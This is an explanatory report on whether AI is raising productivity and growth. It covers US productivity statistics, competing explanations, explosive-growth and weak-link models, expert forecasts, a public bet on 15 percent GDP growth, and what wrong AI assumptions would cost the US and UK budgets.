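| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| 1995–2004, the computing boom | nearly 3.0 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Since mid-2022 | about 2.2 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth has returned to its postwar average after a weak decade, but it hasn't risen steadily as AI has spread. Growth was 2.0 percent in 2023 and 3.0 percent in 2024 (CME Group, *Productivity and Costs*), then 2.1 percent in 2025 (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026).

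Single quarters are a poor guide. The latest annualised rate, 3.6 percent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is well above growth over the whole year. BLS later cut its first estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent.

Economists disagree about why growth picked up. Some of the most impressive figures start in 2022, which makes growth look faster because output per hour had fallen by 1.3 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2022, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022). But there is still a pickup when growth is measured from late 2019. The figures in the table imply growth of nearly 2 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic distorted the figures for those years, so this isn't strong evidence of an earlier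 trend, but it does count against AI as the original cause.

Federal Reserve staff economists reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They did most of their analysis in June 2026, and judge that AI's effects on national productivity have been small so far, though they expect large and lasting effects later. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Syverson suggests that one may be the increase in job changes and new businesses as the economy came out of the pandemic, which may have moved workers into more productive work.

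### The case for labour hoarding

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let the surplus shrink. An office that needs 100 people but employs 110 can raise its output per worker by 10 percent just by not replacing those who leave. It can do that only once, so if Luck is right, much of the faster productivity growth will be temporary.

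Luck tests the idea in three ways, starting with growth accounting. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew at almost the same pace. The slowdown in labour is large enough to account for the whole pickup in TFP. But the same pattern would appear if firms had replaced workers with software. Luck replies that capital growth slowed too, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily in labour-saving technology.

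He also uses a measure from the San Francisco Fed that adjusts TFP for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. This is good evidence against a broad improvement in efficiency that year, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because TFP leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, notes that TFP growth almost halved in 2025, and that capital spending, including spending on AI, was a larger source of productivity growth.

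The second test is to compare the current pickup in productivity with earlier ones. Between 1995 and 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity growth sped up too. After the 2001 recession and the financial crisis, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output. Luck thinks the current pickup looks more like the one in 2009 than the one in the 1990s.

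This is the weakest of the tests. Firms in the 1990s could hire from a growing workforce, but today's firms have fewer people to hire, so a technology boom might not produce the same surge in output. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, points out that lower immigration can raise average productivity by itself, because it removes many workers from less productive industries such as construction. Luck writes that hours are falling, but BLS estimates that they rose by 0.4 percent in 2025.

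For the third test, Luck compared industries. If AI caused the pickup, the industries most exposed to it should have gained the most. He tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None of them predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022 or where productivity sped up. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict where growth in hours slowed, even after he controlled for exposure to AI.

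That is direct support for labour hoarding, but the industry productivity data end in 2024, when firms used AI less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published 2025 figures in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so researchers could extend the test. Luck also overstates his results when he writes that they rule out effects as large as the aggregate forecasts assume, because CBO's allowance of 0.1 percentage points a year is far too small to show up in a comparison like this.

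Other comparisons between industries are slightly more favorable to AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup. Syverson also found a positive relationship, though it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot with little use of AI. He admits that leaving out an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically questionable.

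### Signs that AI is already helping

The best evidence on the other side comes from the technology industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and than in the overall economy. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), points out that information and communications output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He accepts that firms first cut jobs because they had overhired in the pandemic, but he concludes that AI is making a large contribution because the cuts continued while the industry boomed.

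Programmers in the information sector can use AI for much of their work, but the sector also sells AI. If a chatbot company doubles its sales without hiring anyone, its productivity doubles, even if its customers get no more done. We therefore can't tell from the sector's figures how much AI helps the hospitals, shops and law firms that buy it.

History also gives a reason for patience. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides the past into periods of fast and slow growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. For the end of 2025, the model put the chance of a fast-growth period at 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. The bank's economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster also ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computing boom had already begun.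 The results were similarly mixed, and labour productivity again gave the higher probability of fast growth.

So weak TFP growth today doesn't rule out the early stages of a boom, but it is only weak evidence of one. The 1990s are only one precedent, and the model contains nothing about AI, so it would respond the same way to any other cause of faster growth.

### Why large gains in trials can mean small national ones

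The workplace experiments described earlier found average gains of 14 to 81 percent. The national effect is much smaller, partly because AI helps with only some of the economy's work and most people use it lightly.

Estimates of adoption vary with who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025, compared with the 18 percent of firms mentioned earlier. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, which found that 69 percent of firms used AI. A large firm counts as a user if a few departments have tried a chatbot. According to 金融界, the Federal Reserve paper reports that only about 10 percent of workers use AI every day, and that firms tend to use it in a few functions such as IT and marketing.

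A rough calculation shows how much light use matters. Suppose the 10 percent who use AI daily do a quarter of their work with it, and another 30 percent of workers use it for 5 percent of theirs. If AI cuts the time these tasks take by 30 percent, the share of all working time saved is:

(0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.05) × 0.30 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent

If workers turn half of the saved time into extra output, national productivity rises by about 0.6 percent. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.15 percentage points a year, about what the budget offices assume for the future. The shares of work, the time saving and the fraction of saved time turned into output are invented, but they show that a 30 percent gain on individual tasks can coexist with a national effect too small to notice.

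The time people save doesn't automatically become output. An analyst who finishes a report an hour early might spend the hour checking it again or answering email. The employer pays for the same hours and gets the same number of reports, so measured productivity doesn't change. It rises only if the firm gives the analyst more to do or needs fewer analysts.

Managers' accounts fit this explanation. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive and expected larger gains later, but the researchers measured smaller gains than the executives perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs. If firms won some of that demand from competitors, the national gain was smaller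 still, as happened when British firms first got broadband.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. This is weak evidence of productivity gains, because executives who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to say that it works. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, writes in *The AI Moment?* that even firms that call AI useful find little evidence of transformative gains.

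### The productivity J-curve

A firm's measured productivity may also fall while it learns to use AI, because statisticians rarely count the retraining and reorganisation as investment, as they would a new building. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

If a firm with 100 workers producing 100 units of output moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The new methods those five workers are developing are valuable, but the figures don't count them. Once the five return to their old jobs, the new methods let the firm produce 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by almost 16 percent, from 95 to 110, although the real improvement over the old methods is 10 percent.

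Syverson and his two colleagues found that for earlier technologies the dip could last well over a decade and the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent. Weak productivity data in 2026 are therefore compatible with large gains later. This also makes the theory hard to test, because someone who expected a boom could blame the J-curve for ten years of disappointing growth.

Unrecorded investment could hide 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year for three years only if firms raised that investment by 3 percent of output, or nearly $1 trillion a year across the US economy. That is more than they now spend on data centres and the equipment inside them. If most firms are using AI as lightly as the surveys suggest, they are unlikely to be reorganising on that scale. A smaller dip in measured productivity is quite possible, and a larger one could come later, when more firms start to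 rebuild their work around AI.

Some optimists think the American economy has already passed the dip and entered what they call the harvest phase. That would help explain faster growth, but it would also mean that the recent figures overstate the real improvement, because firms would be drawing on investments that statisticians never counted.

### Which forecasts the data can exclude

The data are strong enough to reject the claim that AI is already producing the largest projected gains. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026, according to the Canadian bank BMO. If AI had added 1.8 points over the past year, everything else would have contributed only 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 in the 2010s. But Anthropic was estimating AI's potential,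 so slow growth now doesn't refute its estimates.

An AI effect of 1 point would leave 1.1 points for everything else, which is low but not absurd. The mainstream private forecasts that BMO cites, of 0.1 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade, fit the data easily, as does an effect of zero.

More years of data will help with the large estimates but not with the small ones. To see why, suppose AI starts adding a fixed amount to productivity growth every year, and that growth would otherwise vary randomly around a known trend. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, economists would need:

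years = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ AI effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much growth typically varies from year to year. It was about 0.6 percentage points for 2023 to 2025, or 1.9 if the fall in the year to late 2022 is included. The table uses 1 point. The last column is more realistic, because nobody knows exactly what the trend would have been without AI. It assumes that economists estimate that trend from the twelve years between the financial crisis and the pandemic.

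| AI effect (pp a year) | Years needed if the old trend is known | Years needed if economists estimate it from 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 | never |
| 0.3 | about 87 | never |
| 0.7, the whole pickup since mid-2022 | 16 | never |
| 1.0 | 8 | 23 |
| 1.8 | 2 to 3 | 3 |

"Never" means that the old trend is too uncertain for any amount of new data to reveal the effect. If growth varied by only 0.6 points from year to year, economists who knew the old trend could detect a 1-point effect in about three years, but a 0.1-point effect would take 280 years.

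Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if AI had its full effect from the first year and the data were never revised. Most forecasters expect the effect to build up over time. In March 2026, BLS raised its estimate of average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent after revisions and one new quarter of data. A test that detected a change in growth still wouldn't show that AI caused it.

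Economists can learn more quickly by comparing industries or firms that use AI to different degrees, if they can account for other differences between them. They can also check the assumptions behind each forecast, using surveys and workplace experiments that could show within a few years whether firms are using AI for more of their work and how much time it saves.

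## Could official forecasts be far too low?

Official forecasts could be far too low. Most official estimates are based on roughly what AI could do when researchers last measured it, and on slow adoption by firms. If AI becomes able to do most work, including the research that improves AI, standard growth models allow growth many times faster than today's. Most economists think bottlenecks will prevent that for decades. How long the bottlenecks last depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that still need people, which nobody can forecast reliably.

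### Old measurements of a fast-changing technology

Acemoglu took the figure for exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues. Karger and colleagues describe those ratings as estimates of what GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do with some extra software. BCG assumes that AI never improves beyond its current abilities. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's contribution to growth will fade after 2032, which leaves little room for AI that keeps learning to do new things. CBO's allowance is more recent, but it reflects evidence only up to 3 December 2025.

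Since then AI has begun to do much of the research at the companies that build it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day a human employee worked.

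Adoption could also speed up. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. A chatbot that helps with parts of a job needs similar reorganisation, but an agent that can do the whole job might not. New firms could also use AI agents from the first day and take business from older ones.

The most important omission by most forecasters who use the task-based formula is any effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas. This omission could be small if AI only speeds up a few steps of research, but it would be very large if AI could do all of the research itself.

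### How growth could feed on itself

Economists describe research with an idea-production equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a common version, which we can write as:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas or, in AI research, the quality of the software. E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

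At present most research effort comes from people, whose numbers grow slowly. As A rises, countries need more and more researchers just to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI did all the research, better software would itself supply more research effort, because the same computers could run more AI researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

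growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth then accelerates without limit if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. Each later doubling takes 16 percent less time than the one before, so the second takes about 0.84 years, the third takes about 0.71, and an endless series of doublings fits into about 6.3 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Some physical resource would run short first, so economists read the result as a forecast of extremely fast growth rather than of infinite wealth. If the two exponents were swapped, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the last, and research would slow down even though machines did all of it.

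Past progress gives some evidence on which exponent is larger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, λ is probably larger. But it also argues that limits on parallel work could delay the explosion. A thousand researchers can't finish a chain of experiments a thousand times faster if each experiment depends on the previous result. They also need computers to run the experiments and data to train on, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both as possible constraints.

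Faster software research also has to reach the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research elsewhere leads the economy to a singularity within six years.

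Growth could speed up a great deal even without better research. Trammell and Korinek review models in which machines do all the work of production, including making more machines, and find that growth rises dramatically in them. The reason is simple arithmetic:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With round numbers for today's economy, investment takes 20 percent of output, each $1 of capital produces $0.40 a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually:

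0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3 percent

A country can't raise growth for long just by investing more, because each extra machine adds less output when there aren't enough people to run them all. If machines needed no people, that limit would disappear. Doubling the productivity of capital would then raise growth to 11 percent a year, and also investing 40 percent of output would raise it to 27 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, combine this mechanism with the growth of ideas. Standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if a country can turn output into more workers, by building computers and robots, and those workers also produce ideas that everyone can share. Assuming somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour, they still put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at only about even, because regulation, physical limits or failures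 to control the AI could prevent it.

### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

The main reply is that an economy needs many kinds of work at once. A house needs both a design and a roof, so it would still cost money to build even if the design were free. Economists call the tasks that hold back everything else weak links.

How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if office work becomes 10 percent cheaper compared with physical work, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to physical work. Suppose the economy consists of these two kinds of work, each accounting for half of all costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is:

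output = 1 ÷ (1/office work + 1/physical work)

Start with 2 units of each, which gives an output of 1, and then let AI make office work almost free:

| Office work | Physical work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 4 |

Half of all work has become free by the fourth row, but output has only doubled. The last row shows that if former office workers move into physical work and are just as good at it, they double the amount of physical work and output doubles again.

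In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) do the fourth-row calculation for several cases, leaving the output of the other tasks unchanged. The table applies their formula to two of those cases, then to the example above.

| What becomes free | Share of costs | Gain in output, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
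| Half of all labour, as a stand-in for office work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, and a study they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. At either value, perfect software would barely change GDP, so even an explosion in software research might not show up in growth for some time. But the result is very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists estimate from much smaller changes in the past. Firms given ten or twenty years to redesign their products around free office work might find more ways to substitute it for other inputs than those estimates imply.

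The gains also arrive late. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 2, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. If another 1 percent of the original tasks were automated at no cost each year, output would grow by an extra 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the year after half the tasks had been automated, and 11 percent in the year after 90 percent had been. A small effect in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the effect will still be small in the 2040s.

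### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti build this into a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. The first of their two versions assumes that machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person then rises only from 2.0 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

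Official forecasts that allow 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year for AI are in effect predicting that it will continue the automation of the past seventy years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes a simulation of that case, in which the gain is 4 percent by 2040, or about 0.2 points a year from the simulation's start in 2020.

In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version already looks too fast, since its growth rate for 2020 is 4.2 percent a year, about twice the real trend. Jones and Tonetti describe the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

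The two versions lie on opposite sides of a threshold. Growth in the model explodes if a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ is greater than 1. With their preferred elasticity, it is roughly:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do) ÷ 3

The 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks each year, and the 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. The share of tasks that people do falls by 1.7 percent a year in the first, cautious version, which puts Φ just under 1, and by 4 percent a year in the second, which puts Φ at about 2. The cautious version therefore falls only slightly short of an explosion. Its growth rate would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time.

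The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry, and when. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines across American business might have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. That would make an acceleration much less likely.

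Optimists mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an investor's blog post, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. The disagreement is hard to settle because the tasks that matter most are the last to be automated, and AI has the shortest record on them.

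OpenAI's own figures show weak links inside AI research. Its agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor the training of new models, but in only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. A lab that needs both tasks done still has to wait for its programmers. More output also doesn't always mean more discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied narrowed by almost 5 percent. If AI leads many researchers to the same questions, an estimate of λ based on the number of papers will be too high.

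### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, and 38 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. They asked about US growth, first in general and then if AI progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

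The table gives the median forecasts of average annual GDP growth. Each person also gave a pessimistic forecast, which they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and an optimistic one, which they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The range in the last column runs from the median pessimistic forecast to the median optimistic one.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progresses rapidly | Range for the rapid case |
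|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

All three groups expect more growth than most official and private forecasters do. Eight of the nine outside forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29, including those from CBO, the IMF and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a percentage point below the economists' median. The economists also expect TFP to grow 1.2 percent a year in 2025–29, while CBO expects 0.8 percent. This 0.4-point gap is four times CBO's allowance for AI, though AI may not explain all of it.

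By this standard, official forecasts are somewhat too low, but not far too low. The economists expect surprisingly little growth from even extremely capable AI. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and their median growth forecast under it was only one percentage point higher. In their written answers, they mostly attributed this to slow adoption, but they also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

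The survey may understate the chance of very fast growth. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the forecasts into a single distribution, although some of the AI experts had forecast well above that. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting for experience and region made little difference.

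The answers also predate most of the progress that OpenAI reported this autumn. In April and May 2026, a separate Forecasting Research Institute panel estimated when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anyone who accepts those dates has little reason to expect explosive growth in the 2030s.

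Forecasts between the official figures and explosive growth get less attention. The economist Gad Levanon expects the US economy to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if it avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is about twice CBO's rate, and it doesn't require a singularity or the automation of most jobs.

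### A bet on 15 percent in one year

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether the most extreme forecasts will come true. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who staked the most, win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000.

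GDP per person normally takes about seven years to rise 15 percent. The terms measure the rise from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. They also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

At four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. MacAskill's side may need to think it is well above 20 percent, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer country, where the extra money would matter less to them. Moll would pay MacAskill's own share to charity.

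The stakes may have grown since then. EconoTimes reported in November that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or gain $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

MacAskill would lose even in the faster version of Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth is still below 10 percent in 2040. He could win if events followed Davidson and colleagues' simulation, but only if AI companies fully automated their software research within the next few years. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* records an earlier bet with a much later deadline. Made in 2023, also at four to one, it is on whether world output will rise 30 percent above its previous peak in any year before 2043. Matthew Barnett, who bet that it will, argues that an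 AI workforce could grow far more quickly than a human one because factories can make computers much faster than people can raise children.

### What history can tell us about a new kind of technology

Charles Jones makes the best historical case for caution, in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He points out that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but office workers' productivity has risen by far less. Someone in 1970 could have predicted the fall in computing prices correctly and still been completely wrong about growth.

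This is strong evidence that a technology can improve enormously while growth stays the same. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything, because each of those earlier technologies took over only some tasks. Automation also kept growth going. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower. Growth may have stayed near 2 percent because the pace of automation was steady, in which case much faster automation could bring much faster growth.

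For most of history, income per person barely grew, but its growth rate then rose to around 2 percent a year in the countries that industrialised. If AI adds as many percentage points as industrialisation did, growth would rise from 2 to about 4 percent. If AI instead multiplies growth by as much as industrialisation did, and growth was 0.1 percent beforehand, it would rise twentyfold, to 40 percent. Economists can't determine from a single precedent which calculation is right.

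Extrapolating a long acceleration does not make a forecast safe either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth slowed within about a decade of the forecast as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recalls the episode because the same kind of curve is now popular in forecasts of AI software. Research could also slow if chips, electricity or good problems became scarce.

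Recent growth figures can't settle the question either. In the slower version of their model, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep a few essential tasks. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls to a low rate in the second, but the two paths look the same for 75 years.

In the 1990s, forecasters took about five years to recognise that productivity growth had risen by around one percentage point. Suppose it now jumped from 1.5 to 5 percent a year and stayed there. Under a learning rule that matches their behaviour in the 1990s, forecasters would estimate the trend at 1.9 percent after one year and 2.6 percent after three. By then the economy would be producing about 11 percent more than the original forecast implied, and official projections would still assume that most of the extra growth was temporary.

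## What does a wrong AI assumption cost a government budget?

The American and British budget offices include so little growth from AI in their forecasts that neither government would face a crisis if AI added nothing. Britain would be affected more, because its government has left little room for error in its budget. A government that based its budget on the larger estimates of AI's potential would be taking a much bigger risk.

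### From productivity to the deficit

When people produce more per hour, their wages and their employers' profits usually rise, and households spend more. The government then collects more income tax, corporation tax and sales tax without raising tax rates. Some of its costs rise too. For example, Social Security pensions depend on past wages, and faster growth tends to push up interest rates on government debt.

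CBO's allowance for AI shows how an assumption turns into money. Suppose CBO expects AI to add 0.1 pp a year to growth, and AI adds nothing. After ten years GDP is about 1 percent smaller than forecast. Swagel (2026), in *Testimony About the Budget and Economic Outlook*, puts federal revenue in 2036 at $8.3 trillion, or 17.8 percent of GDP, so the loss in that year is:

- GDP: $8.3 trillion ÷ 0.178 ≈ $46.6 trillion
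- missing output: 1 percent of $46.6 trillion ≈ $466 billion
- missing revenue: 17.8 percent of $466 billion ≈ $83 billion.

This calculation leaves out lower spending, which reduces the loss, and interest on the extra borrowing, which adds to it. In a fuller calculation for an earlier forecast, CBO (2024) found that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, the deficit would be $71 billion larger in the tenth year.

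The losses in earlier years are smaller. CBO regularly publishes ten-year totals for four changes of this kind: slower productivity growth, slower labour force growth, higher interest rates and higher inflation. In the April 2026 edition of *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the four totals range from $166 billion to $379 billion. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Gaudette and Moller (2026) applied the previous year's edition to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's AI projection and found that AI would reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. That projection averages roughly 0.15 pp a year, so each 0.1 pp is worth about $290 billion.

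CBO expects deficits to total $24.4 trillion over 2027–2036, so an AI allowance that proved entirely wrong would add only about 1 percent to that total. The White House's growth forecast carries far more risk because it is 1.2 percentage points a year above CBO's. At the same rate, a budget that relied on it would fall short by about $3.5 trillion if CBO turned out to be right.

### Why £7 billion matters in Britain

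In October 2025, before the OBR lowered its productivity forecast, Christensen and Thwaites calculated that cutting forecast annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would cost the government £14 billion in 2029–30. That is about as much as adding 2p to the basic rate of income tax would raise. If growth stayed low, the cost would rise by roughly £4 billion a year.

IPPR's figure is higher, at £8.7 billion for each 0.1 pp, or about £17 billion for 0.2 pp, because IPPR counted five years of slower growth and Christensen and Thwaites counted four. Both started from the OBR's scenarios, and both results imply that the budget loses about £17.5 billion for each 1 percent shortfall in output.

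We can use that rate to estimate how the AI assumptions affect the budget. If the OBR's allowance for AI grows in a straight line to 0.2 percentage points by 2030, it raises output by about 0.4 percent by 2029–30. The table compares this with the outcome if the Treasury had budgeted on two of the larger estimates described earlier.

| AI effect built into the budget | Extra output expected by 2029–30 | Annual shortfall if AI adds nothing |
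|---|---|---|
| OBR: rising to 0.2 pp by 2030 | 0.4% | £7 billion |
| Top of BCG's range: 0.8 pp every year | 3.2% | £56 billion |
| Figure quoted by the government: 1.5 pp every year | 6.0% | £105 billion |

The last two rows are rough because the OBR's scenarios cover much smaller changes. No British budget has used those estimates, and the table shows that doing so could be expensive if they were wrong.

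Even £7 billion matters because the government's budget rule requires tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. The margin by which the government expects to meet the rule is called headroom. After the October 2026 budget, headroom was £15 billion, down by more than £8 billion because of conflict in the Middle East, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). If AI added nothing, nearly half of that £15 billion would disappear.

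Other errors are often larger. The OBR revises its forecast by an average of £21 billion every six months, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. In the OBR's summary of its October forecast, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, Hall-Strutt (2026) therefore describes the headroom as small compared with the risks.

### Could AI fix the American deficit?

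Some American officials hope AI will do much more than CBO assumes. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes a White House economic team that expects deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" to bring down the debt.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, tested that hope in a working paper for the Brookings Institution. They modelled the federal budget up to 2036 under four scenarios:

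- a broad productivity boom like those of the past
- a boom that also disrupts the labour market
- a boom centred on health
- a combination of all three.

In the most favourable case, a once-in-a-generation boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036. This must be the saving in 2036 alone, rather than a total for the decade, because it equals nearly 5 percent of that year's GDP.

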